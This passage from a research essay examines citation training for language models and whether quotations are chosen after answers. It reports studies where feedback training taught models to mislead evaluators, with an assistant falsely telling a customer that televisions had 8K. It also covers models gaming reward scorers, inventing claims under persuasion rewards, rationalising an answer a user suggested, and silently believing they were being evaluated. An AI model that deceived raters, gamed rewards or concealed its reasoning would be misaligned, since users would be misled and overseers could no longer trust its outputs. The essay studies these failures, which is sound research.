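More importantly, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They showed that the model became more accurate, but not whether its remaining wrong answers became easier or harder to catch. Suppose evaluators would accept 41% of wrong answers before the corrected training and 65% after it, as in the original task-specific experiment. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the number of wrong answers they accept would fall from about 21 to about 18 in every 100 answers. People would be misled slightly less often overall, even though wrong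 answers had become much more convincing.

The control trained on correctness probably used the same shortened stories. If so, the missing text alone did not produce the persuasive arguments, and the reward also had to favour arguments that sounded right.

### What remains in dispute

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They call this "clearly true" in theory and say it has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they question how much it happens when developers train on the judgements of paid annotators. They think the original experiment exaggerated the effect and did not represent the "standard RLHF pipeline" that Wen and colleagues said they were studying.

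In a reply included in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues wrote that they had deliberately used flawed reward models. People with limited time can't check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without the article imitates realistic supervision. They said they had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They added that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that many companies, unlike the leading laboratories, may not be able to afford to train on long texts.

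The reply is fairly persuasive about the reward model, since raters often judge an answer without reading the whole source. It is much weaker on the shortened stories. A developer who wants correct answers would not hide the relevant text from the model, and a model that can't see the text has little chance of learning to be right. The paper discusses neither choice. A table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it leaves the passage out of the other inputs too, so a reader could easily assume the omission was shorthand.

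### When the model has the facts

An experiment with shopping assistants avoids the problem of missing text. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave the assistant a complete table of three products' features, which the customer could not see. The customer asked questions, decided whether to buy and rated the service. In training, another language model played the customer.

The researchers compared these ratings with how useful the advice was. Advice scored 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product that failed to meet their requirement. If the product met it, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the usefulness score fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained assistant said that two of the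 three available had it, although none did.

Liang and colleagues then had the simulated customer learn how the purchase would turn out before rating the assistant. An assistant trained this way told the customer that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

They used Llama-3-8B to test both kinds of assistant on 200 people. The table gives average scores, with satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

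| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with the two assistants until they learned the outcome, so training on ratings given before then would hardly have favoured the honest one. The human study did not include an untrained assistant, so it can't show how much training on immediate ratings increased people's mistakes. But it suggests that a model can learn to mislead even when it has all the facts, if the person rating it can't check them.

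This fits well with the corrected reading experiment. Chandna and colleagues showed the reward model the story, and Liang and colleagues showed the customer the outcome. In both cases the judge could then see something that could expose a false answer, and training led to better answers.

Two other experiments measured changes in the model's language instead of people's errors. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a shopping test, the training also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering. Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, is the most similar of these to cherry-picking a quotation.

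*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a purer case, in which a model was rewarded only for how far it shifted another model's beliefs. Against a stubborn listener, training raised the average shift for the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 from 0.37 to 0.86. Over 100 training steps, invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six on the main test set. No people took part, and a reward for persuasion alone is harsher than one from raters who are trying to pick correct answers. But the experiment shows how quickly invented claims can increase during training when a model is able to make them and nothing penalises them.

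### What carries over to real quotations

Constrained sampling would have kept GopherCite from inventing the statistics about open-access journals, but not from quoting the speech about coming from "beyond the stars". It is unclear how much of the effect would remain if models could not invent quotations, because Wen and colleagues examined the arguments qualitatively and did not count how many false approvals depended on invented text and how many on selected text.

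Their evaluators had the passage in front of them but only three minutes to judge the answer, and reading 5,000 tokens at ordinary speed takes about fifteen. If every quotation had been guaranteed genuine, they would not have had to search for the quoted text and could have spent more time reading the text around it. GopherCite's raters had that guarantee but could not see the surrounding text.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chandna and colleagues, corrected run | GopherCite |
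|---|---|---|---|
| What the trained model sees | About the first 480 tokens of the story | The full story | Up to about 4,096 tokens of retrieved pages |
| What the reward model sees of the source | Nothing, apart from any genuine quotation in the argument | The full story | The title and the chosen quotation |
| Invented quotations | Possible, with no warning | Possible, but marked as unverified | Largely blocked |
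| Human errors on wrong answers, before and after training | Measured | Not measured | Not measured |

GopherCite therefore falls between the two reading experiments. Its model usually has the relevant text and can learn to answer correctly, which was rarely possible with the shortened stories. However, its reward model isn't given the rest of the document. Chandna and colleagues call a similar restriction a major bug, but Menick and colleagues chose theirs deliberately. A genuine quotation gives the reward model more evidence than an argument that might be invented, but nothing in it would reveal that the selection was misleading.

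To test this directly, researchers could train a model on genuine quotations with the full documents in view, then pick questions to which it gives the same wrong answer before and after training. If people accept more of those answers when shown the later quotations, training has taught the model to defend its mistakes. The researchers would also need to report the change in overall accuracy, because a model that is more convincing when wrong may still mislead people less often if it makes far fewer mistakes.

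Fewer of GopherCite's ELI5 answers were plausible when it ranked more candidates, which is a small sign that optimising for the reward model's score can make answers worse in another respect. This may be because an answer that merely repeats its quotation, like the one about strawberries, is easy to support. The decline is much weaker evidence than a rise in false positives, because an answer can count as plausible without being true. With so few questions, a small decline could also be due to chance, and ranking 16 candidates still raised the share of answers judged both plausible and supported.

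## What newer citation rewards pay for, and whether quoting first helps

GopherCite's reward model predicted how convincing people would find an answer and its quotation. Several newer research agents are instead trained on rewards from a second language model, which compares each claim with its cited source. Rewarding support instead of persuasiveness leaves less room for misleading quotations. Whether it also removes the incentive to answer first and look for support afterwards depends on what earns the reward.

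### Scoring support claim by claim

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an agent with 8 billion parameters that searches the web and scientific papers and then writes long reports. It attaches each citation to a particular snippet of retrieved text. The system calculates the citation part of its reward in four steps:

1. It splits the report into claims and records which snippets each claim cites.
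2. The judge scores recall, r. For a claim with a citation, r is 1 if the snippets fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. For a claim without a citation, r is 0 if the judge thinks it needs one and 1 if not.
3. The judge scores precision, p, which is 1 if the cited snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. A claim without a citation gets 1.
4. The system combines the two scores into F1 = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if both are 0, and averages F1 over all the claims.

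The reward is then

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of cited sources that match a retrieved snippet

Suppose a report makes three factual claims. A snippet fully supports the first (F1 = 1), another partly supports the second (F1 = 0.67), and the third lacks a citation it needs (F1 = 0). The average F1 is 0.56. If both cited snippets are real, the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4, or about 0.73.

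The formula does not depend on how the agent arrived at a claim. If the model remembered the third claim and then finds a snippet that agrees, the reward rises from 0.73 to 0.93. The reward encourages post-rationalised citations, because they get full marks while a remembered fact with no citation scores 0. Wallat and colleagues suggested that a model answering from memory should leave out the citation or name its memory as the source. Both options lose marks under this reward, the second because "model memory" matches no retrieved snippet.

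In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted the same reward for another agent of that size, where it makes up a fifth of the total reward. They kept the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but the second part also favours citations that are spread through the report and come from up to six different snippets. Going from one snippet to six adds at most 0.07 to the citation reward and 0.013 to the total, so the wording of the judge's instructions probably matters more. A statement counts as "fully supported" if the snippet supports *most* of its information, whereas GopherCite's raters had to be convinced that the whole answer was true.

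A judge that reads the sources is still much better than one that only looks at the citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes a preference model trained on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the output of post-trained models (those with further training to follow instructions and please users) 86% of the time, because they cited more. Post-trained models also invented far more references when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi concludes that training may have rewarded these inventions, but that this is unproven because the models could simply have been following the instruction. DR Tulu's reward largely closes this loophole, because an invented source matches no snippet.

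The judge can't detect cherry-picking because it doesn't see the snippets that the agent left out, but another part of DR Tulu's reward might. For each training question, a language model reads search results and writes a list of criteria for a good report, such as mentioning two particular benchmarks. It adds criteria during training, after comparing several reports and the searches behind them. If the searches found failed replications of a study, a criterion could require the report to mention them.

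This works only if at least one report mentions them. Training compares eight reports on the same question, so the model learns nothing from a criterion on which all eight score the same, and the system discards new criteria of this kind. Training would therefore not correct an omission that all eight reports share.

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision by 25.2 points and its citation recall by 20.0 on a benchmark of scientific questions. These scores, like the citation reward used in training, measure whether the cited sources support the claims. It is unclear how much of the gain came from that reward. Shao and colleagues continued one training run with and without it and got comparable performance. In the main run, they switched it off after 650 steps because it had stopped helping and was slow to compute, then switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance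 had dropped. The reward may therefore do more to maintain citation quality than to improve it.

### What happens without a reward for support

In *RSAT*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained six small models to answer questions about tables step by step, citing the cells behind each step. The models first learned the format from examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, references to cells that exist, citing few cells per step, and citing cells that support the step, which the paper calls faithfulness. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also removed the support reward and kept the rest.

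To score faithfulness, a separate model reads the cited cells and estimates the probability that the step follows from them. A step that states Team A had 15 wins and cites the cells containing the team's name and that number can score well even if the answering model guessed the number and found the cells later. The score therefore measures citation correctness. The table below lists it as "support", alongside answer F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and the reference answer.

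| Model | Training | Support | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | Examples only | 0.234 | 0.576 |
| | Full reward | **0.977** | 0.619 |
| | Reward without support | 0.117 | **0.635** |
| Llama 3, 8B | Examples only | 0.288 | 0.555 |
| | Full reward | **0.972** | **0.647** |
| | Reward without support | 0.031 | 0.638 |

Without the reward for support, the models still gave good answers and cited real cells, but the cells rarely supported the steps. This agrees with Khan and Bhuyan's finding that rewarding answers alone doesn't improve citations. The support reward had little effect on accuracy. Without it, answer F1 was slightly higher for Qwen and slightly lower for Llama.

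The same model scored support in training and in the final test, so the trained models may have learned to get high scores from that model in particular. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge this problem but give two reasons to worry less about it. The first is that the score collapses without the reward, which they think would not happen if the models were merely gaming the scorer. But models would also need the reward to learn to game the scorer, so we would expect a collapse either way. The second is that answers improved along with support. The table suggests that this was due to the reward for correct answers, because answers improved about as much without the support reward. As they say, people would need to check a sample of the citations.

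### Rewarding dependence on the source

A reward can also test whether the model's statement depends on the cited text. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, did this by deleting parts of the document and measuring how probable the statement remained. Let r be a statement, C the whole document, E the sentences that the model cites for r, and C∖E the document without those sentences. The reward adds two quantities:

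necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C∖E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

Necessity is high if removing the cited sentences makes the statement much less probable. Sufficiency is high if the cited sentences alone keep it probable. The term log p(r | C) cancels when they are added, which leaves

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C∖E)

Suppose the statement is that Lake Placid hosted the Winter Olympics in 1932 and 1980. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

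| Case | Cited sentences only | Cited sentences removed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the only sentence with the dates | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.30 |
| Cites a sentence about ski slopes instead | 0.06 | 0.60 | −2.30 |
| Cites the sentence with the dates, but the model also remembers them | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Two sentences give the dates, and the model cites one | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Two sentences give the dates, and the model cites both | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2.40 |

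Unlike a judge of support, this reward distinguishes the first case from the third. When the model has memorised the dates, removing the sentence makes little difference, so the reward is close to zero. No rater or judge has to find the citation convincing, so a citation is no longer rewarded just for being persuasive.

The last two cases show a weakness of deletion. If either of two sentences would have been enough, removing one has little effect, so a good single citation looks unnecessary. The reward favours citing both, which may be useful to a reader.

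Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a model that other researchers had trained to cite individual sentences. For each statement, they sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. In one example, the model summarised a government report on data privacy. The best candidate cited the three relevant sentences and scored 0.578. The model's original citation, which missed one of those sentences and included an irrelevant one, scored 0.547. Two worse candidates scored 0.461 and 0.375.

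They also trained the model to prefer the improved citations, using about 2,000 documents with questions. Each training pair contained the same statements with the original citations and with the better ones. Citation F1, averaged over five test sets, rose in every version:

| Version | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| Choosing the best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| Training on the improved citations | 77.9 |
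| Both | **79.1** |

Even with this reward, a model trained without correction learned to cite more text instead of better text, because the highest-scoring citations tended to be slightly longer. Its F1 on one test set fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by padding the shorter citations in the training pairs with random nearby sentences, and F1 reached 71.5.

To calculate citation F1, GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement. The results therefore show that rewarding dependence produces citations that better support the statements. Measuring how many citations became more faithful would require a different test, such as changing a fact in the cited sentence and seeing whether the statement changes.

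The way Chuang and colleagues use the reward also limits what it can fix. The model writes each statement before its citation, and both members of a training pair contain the same statements, so the training doesn't favour statements that come from the document. For a remembered statement, the sentence with the dates still gets a higher reward than the one about ski slopes, so the model still cites it. A system could instead label a statement as remembered when even its best citation scores near zero, but it would first have to rule out the case in which two sentences give the same fact.

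A reward for dependence doesn't prevent cherry-picking either. If a model answers "wings" because it read the Red Bull slogan, the slogan is its real source. Citing the slogan scores well because the citation is necessary and sufficient for the answer, even though the answer is wrong.

### Penalising citations that follow planted words

Khan and Bhuyan propose making the planting test part of the training reward. The reward would drop whenever the model's citation moved to the passage with the planted words. A program can check the citation number, so the penalty needs no judge. Khan and Bhuyan have not trained a model with this penalty.

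The penalty would discourage a model from choosing citations by matching words, but a model could avoid it without relying on its sources. A model that always cited the first passage would never follow the planted words, so the penalty would have to accompany a reward for citing passages that support the answer. More importantly, a model could answer from memory, carefully find the passage that states the answer, and keep citing it after the words were planted. It would avoid the penalty every time, but its citations would still be post-rationalised.

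The penalty could also punish a model for obeying the instruction to answer from the passages, and such obedience is the rival explanation of Khan and Bhuyan's original results. Their test always puts the words at the end of the passage. If training did the same, a model might learn only to ignore the ends of passages, so the position would need to vary.

### Choosing the quotation first

Another possible remedy is to reverse GopherCite's order and choose the evidence first, as WebGPT did:

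P(evidence, answer | question, c) = P(evidence | question, c) × P(answer | evidence, question, c)

When the model quotes first, it can't write an answer and then choose a passage to defend it. If it has already quoted the sentence giving 1932 and 1980, the answer "three" will look wrong beside the quote, and training on approval will favour "two". A passage that conflicts with the answer the model would have given can therefore change that answer, which is impossible once the answer is written.

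Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind in *Attribute First, then Generate*. It copies relevant passages from the documents, groups them into a plan with one group per sentence, then writes each sentence from its group and the sentences before it. Each sentence cites the passages in its group. A variant combines the planning and writing steps.

They compared both versions with ALCE, a method in which the model cites documents as it writes. All three used Google's Gemini with worked examples in the prompt. An automatic checker estimated how many sentences had citations that supported them.

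| Task | Method | Sentences supported | Cited text per sentence | Sentences without a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Cites while writing | 49.8% | 2,153 tokens | 26.9% |
| | Selects first | 78.7% | 65 tokens | 0% |
| | Selects first, plans and writes together | **89.3%** | 48 tokens | 0% |
| Summarising | Cites while writing | **88.7%** | 844 tokens | 3.4% |
| | Selects first | 79.5% | 93 tokens | 0% |
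| | Selects first, plans and writes together | 72.8% | 75 tokens | 1.5% |

Selecting first helped greatly with questions but hurt with summaries. Part of the gain on questions came from citing every sentence, but probably not all of it. Even if the checker counted every uncited sentence as unsupported, only about 68% of ALCE's cited sentences had support. The loss on summaries may partly reflect the shorter citations, since a whole document is more likely than a few dozen words to contain support for a sentence. The shorter citations also cut the work of checking facts by more than half.

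More recent work compares citing during and after reasoning, but has not isolated the effect of order. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy's table experiment included a baseline in which the model reasoned to an answer and then, in a second pass, listed the cells behind its reasoning. This baseline did very badly, and they concluded that a model must cite as it reasons. However, depending on the model, 76% to 100% of the second-pass outputs were empty or not in the required format. The trained models had learned that format from examples.

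A fairer comparison is with the same models before training, prompted to reason and cite in a single pass. For Qwen 7B, 56.6% of the single-pass outputs were readable, against 14.0% of those that added citations in a second pass. The average support scores were 0.086 and 0.027. If unreadable outputs scored zero, as the figures suggest, the readable ones averaged about 0.15 for citing while reasoning and 0.19 for citing afterwards. So the baseline shows that small models struggle to produce the format in a second pass, but gives little reason to think they choose worse cells when they succeed.

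In *REFACT*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to quote facts from a long text within their reasoning, before drawing conclusions from them. One part of the reward depends on whether a separate model can work out the correct answer from the quoted facts alone. This test is stricter than asking whether a passage seems to support a given answer, because the second model has to reach the answer itself. However, the test requires questions with known answers, and it checks whether the quotations are sufficient, not whether the first model used them.

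This training raised the average score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 53.0 to 55.3 on five sets of questions about long texts, and shortened its reasoning from 969 tokens to 401. When the text contradicted what the models remembered, the trained models also followed the text more often. Following the text in these cases is better evidence of reliance on the source than a support score, but the training changed much more than the position of the quotations.

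#### Why the order proves little

Putting the quotation first doesn't change which answer and quotation score best together. In the invented Lake Placid example, a misleading sentence scored 0.95 as support for "three", while the best passage for "two" scored 0.9. A model that quotes first can still get 0.95 by quoting the misleading sentence and then answering "three".

The order of the quote and the answer on the page also doesn't show which one the model settled on first. One model might read the documents, pick the most informative sentence and base its answer on it. Another might already be inclined to say "two", look for a sentence that agrees, quote it and then write "two". Both could produce the same texts with the same frequencies, so the equation holds for both.

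For question answering, Slobodkin and colleagues instruct the model to find passages that *answer* the question, which is hard to do without forming some idea of the answer. The later steps also show the model the chosen passages highlighted within their documents, so the surrounding text can still influence what it writes.

The evidence in training examples can also be chosen after the answer. Slobodkin and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model to select passages. They took the correct selections from finished answers and summaries that people or programs had matched to their sources, so the model learned to quote first by imitating choices that depended on a text already written. Jin and colleagues similarly gave the model that wrote their training examples a list of facts already marked as supporting the correct answer.

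One could test part of this by replacing the model's chosen quotation with a different passage before it writes the answer. If the answer changes to match the new passage, the quotation constrains the answer. But this wouldn't show that the model chose the original quotation without favouring a particular answer, because a model can pick a passage to suit an expected answer and still write a different one when given another passage.

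When an agent reasons before it writes, the order of quotations and claims in its report is even weaker evidence of which came first. The instructions for producing DR Tulu's training examples tell the model to reflect on its evidence and plan the structure of its response before writing the final text. An agent could state its conclusion in that plan and then write a report that puts every quotation before the claim it supports. Some models also appear to settle on an answer before they write anything, so testing whether the answer was still open requires examining the model's internal state when it chooses the quotation.

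## Tracing where an answer came from inside the model

In the 2022 interview, Filan suggested a more direct way to find out what GopherCite relied on, which was to measure which parts of the document most influenced its answer and compare them with the quotation. He had in mind a saliency map, which scores each word of the input by its influence on the output. Irving replied that DeepMind's interpretability work would start with language models on their own. He wanted to leave systems with several parts, such as GopherCite, until later because combining everything too early could slow the experiments.

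Researchers have since built several kinds of tracer. Some delete text and measure the effect on the answer, some use the model's gradients or attention to score words, and some follow the computation through individual components of the model.

### Deleting parts of the text

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, trace a statement to the sentences that led the model to write it:

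1. Split the text in the model's input into sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of them and calculate how probable the model's original statement still is. Repeat this at least 32 times with different selections.
3. Fit a simple formula that predicts this probability from which sentences were present.
4. Use each sentence's weight in the formula as its score.

The formula is linear:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

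The left side is the log-odds of the statement, where p is its probability. Each v is 1 if that sentence is present and 0 if not. The constant b estimates the log-odds with every sentence deleted, and each w estimates how much one sentence adds. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes small weights to zero, which saves a lot of computation because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 deletions were enough to score 98 sentences, two of which appeared to be mainly responsible for the answer.

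Deleting the sentences that ContextCite scored highest lowered the statement's probability more than deleting sentences picked by simpler methods, such as similarity of meaning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in the text, so they knew what should have influenced the output. ContextCite ranked these instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

### A worked example

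Suppose somebody asks how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics, and the model has two passages in its context. Passage A says that the Games took place there in 1932 and 1980. Passage B says that the village has hosted them twice. The model answers "two" and quotes passage A.

With two passages, we can test all four combinations of keeping and deleting them. The table gives invented odds of the answer "two" for three models. The ContextCite scores are the weights that best fit all four results, without LASSO's adjustment. Each leave-one-out score is how much the log-odds fall when we delete one passage and keep the other.

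| Model | Neither passage | A only | B only | Both | ContextCite scores (A, B) | Leave-one-out scores (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies mostly on B | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 0.69, 2.77 | 0.69, 2.77 |
| Can use either passage | 1 to 4 | 8 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1.79, 1.79 | 0.12, 0.12 |
| Already remembers the answer | 8 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.11, 0.11 |

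For the first model, passage B multiplies the odds of "two" by 16 and passage A only doubles them, yet the model quoted A. This is evidence that the quoted passage was not the main source of the answer. If A came from an encyclopedia and B from an unreliable website, the quotation would make the answer look better supported than it was.

Passage A still fully supports the answer, and its dates give the reader more to check than B does, so the mismatch doesn't make the quotation misleading. The mismatch also doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since this model would probably get it wrong without the passages. A match wouldn't show that the answer was right, either. *ProvenAI* (2026) sensibly uses separate scores for whether the answer is correct, whether the citations match the expected sources, and whether removing a source changes the answer or the citations.

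The other two models show why redundant sources are a problem. The second model needs at least one of the two passages and the third needs neither, but their leave-one-out scores are almost identical. ContextCite can tell them apart because it sometimes deletes both passages at once. This works less well as the number of copies grows. If ten passages all state the answer, any one of them matters only when the other nine are missing. If each passage has a 50% chance of deletion, that happens on average once in 512 trials, so 32 trials would usually miss it. A researcher could delete all ten together, but would first have to recognise that they state the same fact.

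### Gradients and attention

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced a method called MIRAGE that avoids repeated deletions. It first finds the words in the answer that depend on the documents. For each token i of the answer, it compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the documents:

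mᵢ = KL(probabilities with documents ‖ probabilities without documents)

A token counts as dependent if its m is at least one standard deviation above the average for that answer. MIRAGE then looks for the words in the documents that made the difference. It takes the token the model wrote, yᵢ, and the token it would have written without the documents, yᵢ′, and calculates

aᵢⱼ = size of the gradient of [p(yᵢ) − p(yᵢ′)] with respect to document word j

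This measures how strongly a small change in the model's representation of word j would affect its choice between the two tokens. In one example, the model wrote "smaller" where it would have written "PC" without the documents, and the word "few" in the first document favoured "smaller". MIRAGE cites the documents that contain the highest-scoring words.

On short factual questions in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators about 83% of the time, or 87% after calibration on 142 examples. A much larger model that checks whether a document supports an answer reached 84% with the help of machine translation. Qi and colleagues also tried MIRAGE on ELI5, where two 7-billion-parameter models had written answers with their own citations. Replacing those citations with MIRAGE's raised citation F1 from 30.6 to 45.6 for Zephyr and from 26.0 to 27.6 for Llama 2.

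However, the annotators judged whether each document *supported* the answer, and on ELI5 an automatic checker did the same. These scores therefore measure citation correctness, not faithfulness.

In one of the paper's examples, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms, and it cited a document about security systems. The document says only that the code stops the siren after somebody has set it off. An automatic checker accepted the citation, but MIRAGE linked the sentence to no document. Qi and colleagues count this as a success because the document doesn't support the sentence. But Zephyr may have misread the document, in which case the document did influence the answer and a tracer should have found it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list finding passages that a model misinterpreted as a use for tracing. One could test this by changing "keypad" to "telephone" in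 the document and seeing whether the answer changes.

Attention weights take even less computation to obtain, because the model calculates them anyway. They determine how much each earlier token contributes as the model processes the current one, and a large model has many "heads" that each produce their own weights. Averaging across all the heads worked almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but quite poorly for Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that learns how much to count each head, so that their combined attention predicts the effects of deleting text. It doesn't need to fit a new formula for every answer. But because it learns to predict the effects of deletion, it will also have deletion's trouble with redundant sources.

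### The components that produce a citation

The model writes the citation as well as the answer, and the citation has its own causes. Van Dort and Heuss investigated these in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by activation patching, copying part of the model's internal activity from one run into another. They told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. The model saw a relevant sentence in one run, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and a sentence of the same form about something else in the other.

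After the answer, the model could either open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss measured its preference for the bracket and scored each patch by

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

If the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the patch has restored half the difference.

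Copying the model's internal activity at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss think the model marks a name in the question as one that also appears in the document, then passes that signal to later layers. No single component controls the result. Corrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring any one head typically recovered only 10% to 30%.

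They then changed the strength of the important components. Multiplying these components' output by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the correctness of the answers. Reducing a more strictly selected set of components to 0.6 of their normal strength removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. The decision to cite is therefore at least partly separable from the answer.

Van Dort and Heuss go further and argue that the citation can come from a process running in parallel to the one that produces the answer. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they did not trace how the model produced the answer and so could not measure how far the two processes overlap. When they strengthened the same components on questions that require several documents, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%, which suggests the components do more than produce citations.

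The choice of documents also makes it hard to call name matching a shallow shortcut. The irrelevant sentences had the same form and stated the same kind of fact as the relevant ones, so even a model that read carefully would have to use the names to tell them apart. A better comparison would include a sentence that mentions Uganda but not its capital. If the model still cited that sentence after answering "Kampala", the case for a shortcut would be much stronger.

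A full account would trace both the citation and the answer, and separate the components that recall a fact from those that copy it from the text. Researchers could then check whether a citation depends on the copying.

### Can a tracer tell memory from reading?

Tracing methods can be checked against the replacement test, in which a fact in the passages is changed to see whether the answer changes to match. Abbas and colleagues used the test to compare ten methods. They measured how often each method ranked a random claim from memory above a random claim from the passages, so guessing would score 50%.

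| What the method measures | Average score across six models |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's predictions at the disputed value, with and without passages | 79% |
| The same kind of change, averaged over the sentence | 67–70% |
| Effect of deleting passages or keeping only some | 59–67% |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 51% |

Most of these were Abbas and colleagues' own versions of published methods, but they ran ContextCite itself on Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 50.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 61%. This is compatible with its good results elsewhere, because those tests measured how well it predicted the effect of deleting text, not whether the answer would follow a changed passage. The comparison included only 35 remembered claims from this model, so ContextCite may have a modest ability to detect them.

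The best method compares how certain the model is about a value, such as a date, before and after it sees the passages. If the model already knows the date, the passages barely change its certainty. The method therefore detects what the model knew, which may not be what it used to answer. When Abbas and colleagues considered only values that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without the passages, the method's score fell from 78% to 65%. Tracing is most needed in these cases, because the answer could have come from either the model's memory or the passages.

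The scores would be lower in practice, because the test specified which value to examine. Without that help, the method's score on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 76% to 67%. The automatic labels also have errors. They matched the majority view of three annotators on 83% of 116 claims.

Predictions made with the passages already in view were almost useless for telling the two sources apart. Internal tracing might still work, since different computations can produce the same prediction. Abbas and colleagues did not test MIRAGE or any other method that uses attention or hidden activity, so we don't know whether those methods would do better.

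### Answers settled before the reasons

Finding where an answer came from doesn't establish when the model settled on it. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) says an overseer would ideally be able to ask whether a model's written reasoning matters to its answer or rationalises one "already settled on".

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes a clear case of such rationalisation. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, and told it that they had worked the answer out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied by five and confirmed the 4. An attribution graph, which maps how features inside the model influence one another and the next word, showed that the model had worked backwards from the 4 in the prompt to find a cosine that would produce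 it.

With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, and five times that is about 3.78, which rounds down to the correct answer, 3. The model's working looks convincing because 0.755 does round to 0.8. The 0.8 resembles a quotation chosen after the answer, because it is close to the true value and leads to the conclusion the model started from.

This was a single example, and the researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To test for early answers on a larger scale, researchers can train a probe to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity before it writes any reasons. High accuracy would show that the answer was predictable at that point, but not that the reasons made no difference. A probe can detect something that merely accompanies the answer, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*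 (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists mistaking correlation for cause among the field's difficulties. Researchers would also need to change the activity that the probe reads and see whether the answer changes.

For a system like GopherCite, which reads the documents before it answers, the timing of the probe matters. If the question comes before the documents in the input, the model's activity at the end of the question cannot depend on the documents. A probe at that point could detect an answer from memory, and a second probe after the documents could show whether reading them changed the answer. Even if the answer stayed the same, it might come from both memory and the documents.

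Newer tools make internal activity easier to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to put another's activity into words and a second to reconstruct the activity from those words. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee a faithful description, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports preliminary results from an improved "lens" that reads the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Such a tool might show whether the model already represents "two" when it starts looking for a quotation.

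This kind of evidence may become more important as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that can work out an answer silently has less need to reach it through the reasons and quotations it writes.

### The cost for research agents

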